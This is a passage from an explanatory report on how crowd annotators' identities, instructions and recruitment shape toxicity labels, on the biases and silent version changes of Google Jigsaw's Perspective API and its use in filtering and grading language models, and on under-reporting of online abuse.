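| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

Grouping annotators by gender, age, education or sexual orientation gave no statistically significant improvement over grouping them at random. However, all three versions of the model had already learned from each annotator's own labels. Demographics added nothing to that knowledge, but they might still help predict the labels of an annotator the model hasn't seen before.

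A later paper, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), did test models on annotators whose labels were not in the training data. It combined five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The researchers trained versions of the language model Llama 3 to predict each person's label. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

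When the test used new texts but annotators from the training data, the demographic details improved the predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. The demographic details barely helped when the annotators were also new. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the small gain from demographic details to people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. For them, the details identified the individual, so the model could use what it had learned about how that person tended to answer. The details did not consistently improve predictions for people whose profile many others shared.

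These results cover four traits and annotators in the United States. They don't include politics or racist beliefs. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, both had stronger links with ratings of anti-Black posts than gender or race did.

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) dispute the 2023 result, arguing that single traits are too crude and that the earlier model had too few labels per person to learn from. Using data from the same toxicity collection, they gave their models a combination of traits, including politics, income and religion. The best model scored 0.645 out of 1 at finding the comments an annotator had called toxic, compared with 0.543 for a model with a separate predictor for each person and no demographic details. On a hate speech dataset, the scores were 0.725 and 0.608.

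This doesn't settle the matter, because Zhang and Çöltekin used separate texts for training and testing but didn't separate the annotators. They report 2,316 annotators in the hate speech data, with 2,315 in the training set and 2,263 in the test set, so nearly everyone in the test set had also supplied training labels. A detailed combination of traits could therefore have identified an individual annotator, as it did in the 2025 experiments. Zhang and Çöltekin's comparison model was also at a disadvantage, since it had to learn each person's habits from about 20 labels or fewer.

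No description of the annotators can explain all the variation in their labels. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites work in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time.

### How a small gap between groups can change a label

Two groups' average ratings can differ reliably even when their individual ratings overlap heavily. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 0.30 standard deviations more offensive, on average, than white participants did. If the ratings in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. Race would therefore predict an individual participant's rating only slightly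 better than chance.

A gap like this can still decide a label. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another would call a borderline comment toxic. Knowing an annotator's group lets you guess their answer correctly 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. But by majority vote, a panel of five from the first group would label the comment toxic 59% of the time, and a panel of five from the second group 41% of the time. With panels of 101, the figures are 84% and 16%.

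Combining many judgements cancels out most of the individual variation and leaves the difference between the groups. So demographics can matter a great deal for deciding whom to recruit, even if they barely help predict one person's label. The choice of annotators matters mainly for borderline comments. If 5% of one group and 15% of the other called a comment toxic, the gap would be just as wide, but a large panel from either group would label it non-toxic.

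### Do the splits follow group lines?

Suppose half the annotators think a comment is harmless and half think it is extremely toxic. The average rating lands in the middle, where nobody is. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, use a measure that detects this pattern by checking how far a histogram of the ratings departs from a single peak. It starts at the tallest bar and moves outwards in both directions. If there is only one peak, every bar is at most as tall as the one before it. Where a bar is taller, there is a second peak, and the measure is

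polarisation = largest rise from one bar to the next ÷ height of the tallest bar

The polarisation score is 0 if no bar rises as you move away from the tallest one. Suppose 20 people rate a comment from 1 to 5, and the five ratings get 10, 2, 1, 2 and 5 votes. The tallest bar is at 1, and the largest rise moving away from it is from 2 votes to 5. Dividing that rise of 3 by the tallest bar's 10 votes gives a score of 0.3. Two equally tall peaks with an empty bar beside the second would score 1.

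A researcher can check whether annotators split along group lines by comparing the polarisation score for all annotators with the score within each group. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos illustrate this with simulated ratings of a misogynistic comment. Polarisation is 0.62 overall, but only 0.10 among the women and 0.37 among the men. Gender explains much of the split, because most women gave similar ratings, as did most men, but the two groups clustered around different values. Some men may have disagreed with the rest, since polarisation among them is still 0.37.

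They then looked at how much of the polarisation in real datasets could not be explained by any grouping of annotators. For each comment or conversation, they searched for a set of at least three annotators whose ratings had a single peak, regardless of what those annotators had in common. In the Kumar and Sap datasets, which have about five or six ratings per comment, some comments had no such set. In the two DICES datasets of chatbot conversations, which have roughly 70 to 120 ratings per conversation, every conversation had one.

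This doesn't prove that the disagreements in the smaller panels were unrelated to group membership. If three people give ratings of 1, 3 and 5, the histogram has three separate peaks and the maximum polarisation score. With five annotators, there are only 16 possible sets to try. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that these panels lacked people who would have formed a like-minded group. But the small number of ratings can't be the whole explanation, because random samples of as few as five annotators from DICES still left nothing unexplained. The DICES conversations were also much less divisive.

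They compared polarisation within each known group with the average for random groups of the same size. They conclude that gender and race consistently explain part of the disagreement. In their table of significant results, race appears in three of the four datasets and gender in two. Most of the effects are small on a scale from −1 to 1. In one of the DICES datasets, for example, they were 0.028 for men and −0.025 for women. The largest, 0.53, was for transgender annotators and is based on only 31 cases. The direction of these effects is hard to interpret because the paper's formula contradicts its explanation of positive and negative scores.

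Their estimates of polarisation became steadier as they added annotators, with little further gain after about 20 per item. That is far fewer than DICES used, but several times more than the three or five that most datasets have. Kumar and colleagues chose five after a pilot in which five ratings gave nearly the same result as ten for 78% of comments. They were estimating what share of people would call a comment toxic, which takes fewer ratings than detecting whether raters form two camps. The figure of 20 comes from the two DICES datasets, since no others had enough ratings per item to test it.

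### Instructions, pay and recruitment

The same workers can give very different labels when the task changes. After the yes-or-no question, Hettiachchi and colleagues gave their workers another 15 tweets and asked them to choose between five kinds of hate speech and "not hate speech". The share of tweets flagged as some kind of hate speech rose from 29% to 45% among left-leaning workers and from 42% to 68% among right-leaning workers. Both increases were larger than the original gap between the two political groups. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have contributed, but offering five hate speech options and only one alternative probably encourages people to flag more tweets.

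Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other crowd workers while they labelled tweets. One said he would use his own idea of hate speech if the instructions only told him to "annotate hate speech", but would follow a definition if they supplied one. Another followed definitions she disagreed with. Several said a requester might refuse to pay for answers that looked subjective. A more experienced worker felt secure enough to rely on his own judgement.

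If most crowd workers behave like this, differences between groups should be largest when the instructions leave the most room for opinion. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal reactions and did not strictly define toxicity. They acknowledge that datasets with detailed rules may show less variation, so their effect sizes may not apply there.

A written rule doesn't necessarily remove the influence of annotators' politics. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers were told that they were moderating a real website that was banning political content. Some answered only the question "Is this political?", while others applied Twitter's official policy. The workers' politics affected how well they identified political posts, and also seemed to affect how much a more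 specific policy helped. Combining the answers of workers with different views gave the best results, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

Pay influences who takes part and how carefully they follow the rules. Kumar and colleagues paid one dollar for a survey that took a median of 13 minutes, or about $4.60 an hour, which will attract some people and put off others. None of these studies varied the pay to measure its effect on the labels, so the evidence that pay changes people's answers comes from the interviews.

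Recruiters also screen workers before showing them any comments. Both Kumar and Hettiachchi required an approval rate of about 95% on earlier tasks, and Hettiachchi also required more than 1,000 completed tasks. A worker's approval rate falls when requesters reject their work. If requesters reject people for disagreeing with the majority, this screening will remove dissenters before the task begins, and the finished dataset will have no record of them.

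Most of the findings about identity and belief come from annotators in the United States, where categories such as "conservative" and "minority" have particular meanings. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which crowd workers from 50 countries rated how hateful social media comments were. Average ratings differed significantly between countries, but individuals differed more than countries did.

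## What happened when crowd-labelled toxicity became a standard measure?

Perspective API is a free service that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained it on crowd labels and launched it in 2017. News sites used it to sort their comments, researchers to measure abuse, and language model companies to test their models. Jigsaw is closing it on 31 December 2026 because, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool.

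*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The staff concluded that abuse drives people out of online discussions, and that human moderators can't read comments fast enough to prevent it. Perspective only supplied a score, and each site decided how to use it. Some warned people before they posted a high-scoring comment. Others showed moderators the highest-scoring comments first, or published low-scoring comments without human review.

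At its peak, Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. The reasons they suggest for researchers adopting it have little to do with whether its scores were right: it was free and fast, Google's name made it credible, and other researchers were already using it, which made results easy to compare.

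### How crowd ratings became a score

Jigsaw published some of its training material, including ratings of the Civil Comments archive. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, between three and ten people usually rated each comment. If seven out of ten called a comment toxic, a model trained on the data should predict a 70% chance that a reader would find it toxic. The model also makes this kind of prediction for comments nobody has rated. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research group behind Perspective, describes these predictions as based on similarity to comments that people have said are toxic.

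A Perspective score predicts what share of people would consider a comment toxic. Perspective's documentation, which a user quotes on GitHub, gives the example of "You are an idiot" scoring 0.8 because eight out of ten people would see it as toxic. The score doesn't measure how much harm a comment does, so a mild insult that everybody notices can score higher than a coded threat that only its target understands.

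Hartmann and colleagues argue that the score isn't a reliable forecast either. Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a collection in which half the comments were toxic, but few real sites have such a high proportion. Suppose four in five of the comments scoring 0.8 in such a collection are toxic. On a site where only one comment in ten is toxic, about 31% of the comments with that score would be toxic. Most users of the service nevertheless turned the score into a yes or no. According to *Toxic Bias* (2023), they generally counted a text as toxic if it scored above a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7.

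Perspective's users and its annotators also worked from different definitions. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive somebody out of the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues report that the annotators' instructions let them apply the label if either condition held. Under those instructions, annotators could label a friendly "you idiot, that was brilliant" as toxic because it is rude, even if it would make nobody leave.

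The second condition is also doubtful in itself. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. Whether a comment drives people away depends partly on who is reading, since some readers leave when a discussion turns nasty and others stay to watch or join in.

Jigsaw never documented who Perspective's annotators were, exactly how they labelled the training text or where all of it came from. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reports that Jigsaw did release individual ratings by almost 9,000 people for one public dataset. But Perspective's models covered 18 languages and were trained on 38 million records, and outsiders can't tell how closely those 9,000 people resemble everyone who labelled the records.

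### Similar sentences with very different scores

People outside Jigsaw could test Perspective by sending it pairs of sentences that should get similar scores. Fortune (2017) reported one such test by the technology site Engadget. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared phrases in African American English with equivalents in general American English. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Baker and colleagues, 2021) looked at words that matter in India.

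| Tested by | Sentence | Score | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engadget | "I am a gay black woman" | 0.87 | "I am a man" | Very low |
| Sap and colleagues | "I saw his ass yesterday" | 0.95 | "I saw him yesterday" | 0.06 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | A common Hindi insult, followed by "let it go!" | 0.10 | An English insult with a similar meaning, followed by "let it go!" | 0.97 |

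A site that blocked everything scoring above 0.7 would have blocked the first three sentences in the left-hand column, which are harmless, and published the Hindi insult. The testers chose these sentences because they expected Perspective to score them wrongly, so the table can't show how often such mistakes occurred.

### Why "gay" raised the score

We know the cause of the first of these errors because Jigsaw's own researchers could examine the training data. Dixon, Li and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, 2017) studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About one comment in ten was toxic, so more than half of the comments containing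 "gay" must have been toxic, and the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page about the case, says that Jigsaw had checked the labels before anyone reported the problem, and that a second check found the labels on these comments correct. Most comments in the data that mentioned certain identities really were abusive. The data lacked non-abusive comments in which people mentioned being gay or Muslim. Replacing the annotators would not have helped, because any careful reader would have labelled the abusive comments the same way.

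Dixon and colleagues instead added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by putting different identity words into the same templates. For each word, they measured how far its false alarm rate was from the overall rate. The sum of these gaps fell by 29%. The sum rose slightly when they added the same number of random passages, so the extra data alone didn't explain the improvement. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

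The repair left large differences between the words. It also covered only words on a list the researchers had written, and dialect is harder to reduce to a list.

### What annotators knew about a tweet's dialect

Sap and colleagues examined two large collections of crowd-labelled tweets, including the one Davidson and colleagues made. In both, tweets that a language model rated as likely to be in African American English were more likely to carry an "offensive" or "abusive" label. The researchers then trained a classifier on the Davidson tweets. Among tweets that the crowd had not labelled offensive, the classifier marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white speakers.

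The researchers built that classifier themselves, but they also ran tweets through Perspective in December 2018. The correlation between African American English and Perspective's toxicity score was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. The labelled collections contain much more swearing and abuse than ordinary tweets, which probably gave dialect more chance to affect the score. A moderator who reviews borderline posts would therefore see the problem more often than the random sample suggests.

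Sap and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets to test whether knowing more about a tweet would change the ratings. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group rated tweets in African American English as offensive.

| What the workers saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
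|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first group were statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%. The workers came from the same online marketplace, and about three quarters of each group were white. The information workers receive can therefore change a crowd label even when researchers don't deliberately change whom they recruit.

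Why the ratings fell is less clear. The extra instructions also told workers that certain words are harmless in African American English, so some workers may have just been following them. Sap and colleagues add that some may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. The experiment didn't ask speakers of the dialect for their own ratings, so it can't show how close the new labels came to theirs.

### Reclaimed slurs

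The instructions in that experiment gave annotators a clue about who was speaking, but Perspective receives only the text. That difference matters a lot for reclaimed slurs, which may be friendly from one speaker and hostile from another.

Chance and colleagues studied three such slurs. They asked annotators from the targeted communities whether a moderation system should report each text as hate speech, once supposing the author belonged to the group and once supposing the author was an outsider. They then compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For the n-word, the average gap between the two was 0.42 when annotators supposed the author belonged to the group and 0.14 when they supposed an outsider. So Perspective's scores were much closer to the annotators' judgments of outsiders using the word. Perspective scored all 100 texts containing the word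 at 0.40 or higher.

The other two slurs did not follow this pattern. For the slur against gay men, the gaps were 0.31 and 0.30, so knowing the author's identity would hardly have helped. One of the largest errors was on a tweet about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used the word as British slang for a cigarette. For the slur against women, Perspective matched the annotators slightly better when they assumed the author was a woman. These gaps are rough estimates, because only six to nine people judged each text and they often disagreed.

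### Insults in other languages

Perspective missed the Hindi insult in the table even though the insult appeared in an English sentence, as it often does in Indian posts. To look for similar failures, Ghosh and colleagues searched 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they picked out words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective had scored as toxic. They then replaced "person" with each word in 33 template sentences, recorded how the scores changed and grouped words that had similar effects.

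One group contained words such as "muslim", "hindu" and "feminist", which raised Perspective's toxicity score most when the rest of the sentence was neither clearly friendly nor clearly hostile. Another contained local slurs, which affected the score much less than well-known English insults did. Ghosh and colleagues then asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. Raters in India found the first group no more offensive than words that hardly changed the score, but found the local slurs offensive. These ratings suggest that, for India, Perspective scored sentences containing the first group too high and those containing local slurs too low.

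In Nigeria, however, raters found the first group more offensive than the researchers had expected, and even slightly more offensive than the supposedly missed slurs. Some of what looked like bias to researchers at an American university and Google may have matched local opinion. The errors can also occur in languages that Perspective officially covers. According to Hartmann and colleagues' summary, *Toxic Bias* found that German text scored higher than comparable content in other languages.

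### What outsiders cannot find out

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of bias in a toxicity model: who wrote the comments, who labelled them and how they were selected for labelling. The instructions given to annotators are a fourth. There is evidence that several of these matter. Dixon and colleagues traced the "gay" error to the selection of texts, and Sap and colleagues changed labels by changing what annotators were told. According to Perspective API's list of its team's research, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues found in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) that annotators' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled the toxicity of comments about identity.

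None of this shows how much each source contributed to Perspective's own errors. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders can measure the over-flagging of African American English but can't establish whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the texts. Anyone repairing the model needs to know which it was. If the annotators misread the dialect, Jigsaw could hire people who speak it. If the instructions were the problem, the same annotators could relabel the tweets with better ones. If the training texts contained too few harmless tweets in the dialect, neither step would be enough.

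Perspective may not have been worse than its rivals. Jigsaw published its own findings about the identity problem and in 2019 ran a public competition to reduce it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider. They also point out that Perspective's failures are well documented because its developers released so much, and that there is no comparable evidence about closed competitors. In realistic tests of hate speech detection, Perspective performed poorly but beat the models academics had built.

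### How the scores entered language models

A language model learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. If that text contains abuse, the model can produce abuse. Developers needed a cheap way to find toxic text and to check what their models wrote, and Perspective could do both.

Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their survey by how the researchers had used the service:

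| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to compare with other abuse detectors | 83 |
| A tool for testing what language models write | 61 |
| A tool for measuring online discussion | 50 |
| A filter for the text that models learn from | 29 |
| The subject of a critique | 18 |

In the second, third and fourth uses, researchers mostly treated the scores as measurements, and some applied them to things Perspective was never built to detect. Other researchers compared its toxicity scores with human judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best result at any cut-off was 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

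Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop with three parts, the first of which is labelling. Researchers scored texts with Perspective and then used the scores as gold labels. The best-known example is RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of the score range. The scores were Perspective's predictions of how a crowd would label the sentences, not labels from an actual crowd, and other researchers trained their own systems on these predictions.

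Some developers also used Perspective to filter the training text for language models, dropping whatever scored too high. Hartmann and colleagues say that Google and DeepMind have reported doing this. If Perspective wrongly gives high scores to African American English, reclaimed slurs and discussions of gay life, the filter removes too much of them, and the model is trained on fewer examples of how people ordinarily use that language. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering on Perspective, warned that developers who remove too much text may end up with a model that can't talk about some identities, or that treats "gay" as a toxic word.

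The third part is grading. RealToxicityPrompts splits each sentence in half. A researcher gives the first half to a language model, and Perspective scores the model's continuation. Vasserman told Tech Brew that this had become the standard test of toxicity in language models, and that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it.

Suppose two language models each write 100 harmless stories about a wedding. The first was trained on unfiltered text and sometimes writes about two men getting married. Perspective wrongly scores 20 of its stories as toxic. The second was trained on Perspective-filtered text that contained few harmless mentions of gay couples, and it never writes about them. None of its stories scores as toxic. The second model therefore gets the better safety score, although all the stories were harmless and the filtering made it less useful to gay readers. The developer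 takes the better score as proof that the filter worked.

Here the filter and the test make the same error, so the test can't reveal it. Human readers, or a tool with different faults, might. Hartmann and colleagues do not measure the size of this effect in any real model. They say their account of the loop rests on their survey and on qualitative evidence, and not every developer who used Perspective for testing also used it for filtering. The parts of the loop are well documented, but its total effect on language models is unknown.

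### How the standard changed without notice

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, sometimes to correct biases that critics had found, so the same sentence could get one score in 2020 and another in 2023. Jigsaw told users that it could not announce every update, and researchers who compared scores from different years might not know that the measure had changed.

For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore the RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023. Perspective had first scored them before September 2020. They report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, but their printed counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%. Around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the top quarter of the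 score range, about 5,000 remained there.

They also rescored the same output from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for less than six months. The scores of 13 models changed, which altered 24 places in the ranking by share of toxic output. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

This can make a new safety method look better than it is. Researchers often copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers and run Perspective only on their own. Because newer versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores, the new method would seem to have reduced toxicity even if it had done nothing. Pozzobon and colleagues found such a case in a method called UDDIA, whose designers had compared it with older results taken from another paper. A few months later, UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity on the same texts had dropped from 33% to 24%. When the researchers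 rescored all the methods together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than it had in the published comparison.

The new scores may well have been better than the old ones, but without an independent set of human judgements, a researcher can tell only that the two versions disagree, not which is closer to what readers think. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun either version. Hartmann and colleagues spent the summer of 2026 collecting Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that later researchers will at least have a record of the final version. They have also asked Jigsaw to release its old models and annotation guidelines.

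### Do language models escape the problem?

Some of the available replacements were also trained on Jigsaw's crowd labels. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on the datasets that Jigsaw released for its public competitions. Its makers warn that it treats swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Chance and colleagues, who are critics of Perspective, used Detoxify to choose the texts in their study of slurs.

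Another option is to use a general language model to label the text. This removes the crowd from the labelling step, but the model learned to judge language from text that people wrote, in some cases text that Perspective had filtered. It can also have its own bias, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did against comments containing "you" in the study by Yue and Vance.

Hartmann and colleagues tried a language model on a much more factual job. One of them labelled papers by how each had used Perspective, and GPT-5 mini did the same from the same extracts. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a paper belonged in the survey, but only 80% of the time on the type of use. The researcher then rechecked every disagreement and changed only three labels for type of use. This doesn't prove that the model was wrong in all the other cases, because the researcher was reviewing their own work. But it shows that a language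 model can differ from a careful human reader even on a task that doesn't depend on anyone's values.

For toxicity, the harder question is which humans the model agrees with. A single agreement score against a majority label can't show this, for the same reason that it can't show a bias in the crowd, so researchers have to compare the model with each group of annotators separately. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos describe a 2026 study by Giannoutsos and colleagues that does this after setting aside disagreements that looked trivial, but they object that the study relies on ordinary agreement scores, which they consider unreliable for small groups. If only one or two members of a minority rated each comment, a language model could appear to disagree with that minority because those few people were unusual.

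### Moderation models that follow a written policy

Some newer systems let developers decide what counts as a violation. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models built for moderation. A developer writes a policy in ordinary words and sends it to the model along with the text to be checked. The model judges whether the text breaks the policy.

Perspective gave the sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.95. A site that disagreed could only raise its cut-off, which would also let through real abuse. With a policy-based model, the site could write "flag insults aimed at a person, but not casual swearing", and the model should let the sentence pass. A site that wanted to ban all swearing could write that instead. Neither policy requires new annotators or retraining.

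A developer can also give a policy-based model information that crowd raters never had. The raters who judged "People like you are why this town is finished" did not see the comment it answered. Given both comments and a rule about attacks on immigrants, the model may be able to work out who "you" refers to. Hartmann and colleagues accept that policy-based models handle context better than Perspective did.

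But somebody still has to choose the definition, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that this is now whoever writes the policy. A crowd label at least draws on several people's answers, even if the majority outvotes some of them, whereas a policy may reflect the view of one employee or one company's lawyers. If that person writes "flag all slurs", a model that follows the policy correctly will flag reclaimed slurs too, however many members of the community object.

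People can read a published policy and argue with it, which they couldn't do with the unrecorded opinions of Perspective's annotators. But a written policy leaves some cases unsettled, whether a model or a human annotator applies it. A model decides those cases using whatever it learned in training, so the policy's author controls only part of the outcome.

Unannounced changes also remain a problem. OpenAI's free moderation service, which uses 13 fixed categories, is available under a name that always points to the latest model, so the model can change while the name stays the same. Developers who use policy-based models can choose a fixed version of the model, but Hartmann and colleagues say these developers track changes to their policies no more carefully than developers tracked changes to earlier models. If someone edits one sentence of a policy without recording the change, the number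 of "toxic" posts can rise or fall overnight even though users' behaviour hasn't changed.

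## Who reports harmful content, and what goes unreported?

Unlike annotators, who judge whatever a dataset's makers give them, users decide what to report, and they often report nothing. *Online Nations Report 2025* (2025), from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, covers a June 2025 survey of adults who had recently come across something potentially harmful online, from scams to hate speech. Asked about the latest case, 35% said they had reported or flagged it, and 40% said they had scrolled past or done nothing.

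### The steps before a report

For abusive posts, the reporting rate is the chance that somebody sees the post, minds it, knows how to report it and thinks reporting is worth the trouble, so

reports = real incidents × reporting rate

A company usually knows only how many reports it receives. If it receives 500, there may have been 1,000 incidents if users reported 50% of them, or 5,000 if they reported 10%. If reports double after the company makes the report button easier to find, users may be suffering no more abuse than before.

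Because the four chances multiply, modest differences at each step can produce a large difference in the reporting rate. Suppose each post has one reader. If 84% of cases get through each step, the reporting rate is about 50%, but it falls to about 25% if only 71% get through each step.

A post is more likely to be reported if many people read it. If each reader independently has a 2% chance of reporting a post, the chance of at least one report is 18% with 10 readers and 87% with 100. Abuse in a private message or a small group is therefore less likely to reach the complaint log than abuse on a celebrity's page. If everyone in a group approves of a post, a thousand people may read it without anyone reporting it.

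### Where people drop out

People differ in how much harmful content they see. For Ofcom's *Experiences of hateful content* (2026), YouGov surveyed 4,443 UK adults. Over the previous year, 77% of adult internet users had seen hateful content, and the figure was higher among minority ethnic groups (85%) and LGBTQ+ adults (90%). Among LGBTQ+ adults, 78% had seen homophobic content, compared with 47% of other adults. Part of that gap may exist because readers who don't understand a coded insult won't remember it as hateful.

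Many people who see harmful content don't much mind it. In the 2025 survey, only a quarter of adults were "really bothered or extremely offended" by their latest encounter, though 62% were when the content was hateful. Among those who did nothing, 47% didn't think the content was serious enough. Some of this inaction is reasonable, because the survey's list of potential harms included mild ones such as unwelcome friend requests.

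Not knowing how to report is a smaller obstacle. Of the people who took no action, 10% didn't know what to do or whom to tell, including 15% of those aged 55 and over. In *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms*, a survey of 1,067 UK adults, Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024) found that 86% had heard of reporting tools.

Ofcom found that 21% of people who took no action over harmful content doubted that a report would achieve anything. The experience of people who did report content partly supports this doubt. Only 19% said that the platform had removed what they reported, and 52% said nothing had happened yet. In the survey by Bright and colleagues, 18% of people who had used reporting were always satisfied with the outcome, compared with more than 60% for blocking, which works immediately and doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

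Some people also report less because they expect platforms to ignore them. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed had become selective about reporting because platforms ignored so many flags. Another saw a post accusing a sexual assault victim of lying and thought it should come down, but didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. If many users behave like this, a company that ignores one kind of abuse will receive fewer reports of it and may conclude that the problem is shrinking.

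Estimates of how common reporting is vary widely with the survey question. About 60% of the people in the 2023 survey who knew about reporting had done it at least once. In an earlier Ofcom survey, only 20% of users who came across harmful content had reported it. Bright and colleagues suggest that behaviour may be changing quickly, but the two questions also differ. Someone who has reported one post in ten years counts in the first figure and probably not in the second.

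Children seem to report even less. According to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025), 11% of those aged 11 to 17 who had recently come across harmful content reported it. All these figures depend on people remembering accurately and answering honestly. They also measure the share of people who report, not the share of harmful posts that get reported.

### The burden on targeted groups

These surveys mostly suggest that people who suffer the most abuse are more likely than others to report it. Ofcom found that 43% of Black users had reported the last harmful thing they saw, compared with 35% of all users. In Bright and colleagues' data, the odds of ever having reported something were 38% higher for women than for men with similar worries about online harm and similar experience of it. Internet Matters' *Understanding and improving how children report online harm* (2025) gives reporting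 rates of 54% for vulnerable children and 33% for others.

A group that reports a larger share of the hateful posts it sees can still leave more of them unreported if it sees more. For example, someone who sees 200 hateful posts in a year and reports 43% of them leaves 114 unreported, while someone who sees 100 and reports 35% leaves 65. These surveys also classify respondents by their own identity, but the reporting rate for abuse aimed at a group depends on everyone who sees it, including people outside the group.

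Reporting takes time and can carry risks. Several participants told Zhang and colleagues that they had to flag more because their identity exposed them to more abuse, and that platforms' categories often didn't fit what they had seen. One received insulting private messages after she spoke out against a post and flagged it. Everyone in the study had flagged something within the past month, so the study can't measure how many other people had given up on flagging.

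### What a classifier learns from unreported posts

Suppose two groups each receive 1,000 abusive posts. Users report 50% of the posts aimed at the first group and 25% of those aimed at the second. The company labels reported posts as abusive and all others as clean, then trains a classifier on these labels.

| | Aimed at first group | Aimed at second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
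| Reported, so labelled abusive | 500 | 250 | 750 |
| Unreported, so labelled clean | 500 | 750 | 1,250 |
| Score the classifier learns | 0.50 | 0.25 | |
| Posts caught with a cut-off of 0.4 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The classifier has learned how likely each kind of post is to be reported. If the company acts on posts scoring above 0.4, it catches every abusive post aimed at the first group and none aimed at the second.

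When the company tests the classifier on similar posts with report-based labels, it appears to catch 500 of 750 abusive posts, or 67%. In fact it catches 1,000 of 2,000, or 50%. The company could discover the difference between the groups by testing them separately, since even with report-based labels the measured catch rate would be 100% for one and 0% for the other. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 would let the classifier catch all the abuse, but the test would wrongly count 75% of the posts it caught in the second group as false alarms, because nobody had reported them.

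Researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. "Positive" here means abusive, and the unlabelled posts include both harmless ones and abusive ones that nobody reported. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, compare it to medical records, which list the diseases a patient has been diagnosed with but not the ones the patient doesn't have. They call the assumption that every unlabelled example is negative the simplest and most naive one. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) uses the term "disparate censorship" for a related problem, in which some groups are tested less than others and the data counts untested people as negative.

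Storing unreported posts as clean does less damage if every abusive post has the same chance of being reported, whatever it contains and whoever it targets. Bekker and Davis call this assumption "selected completely at random". If that constant chance is c, then for any post

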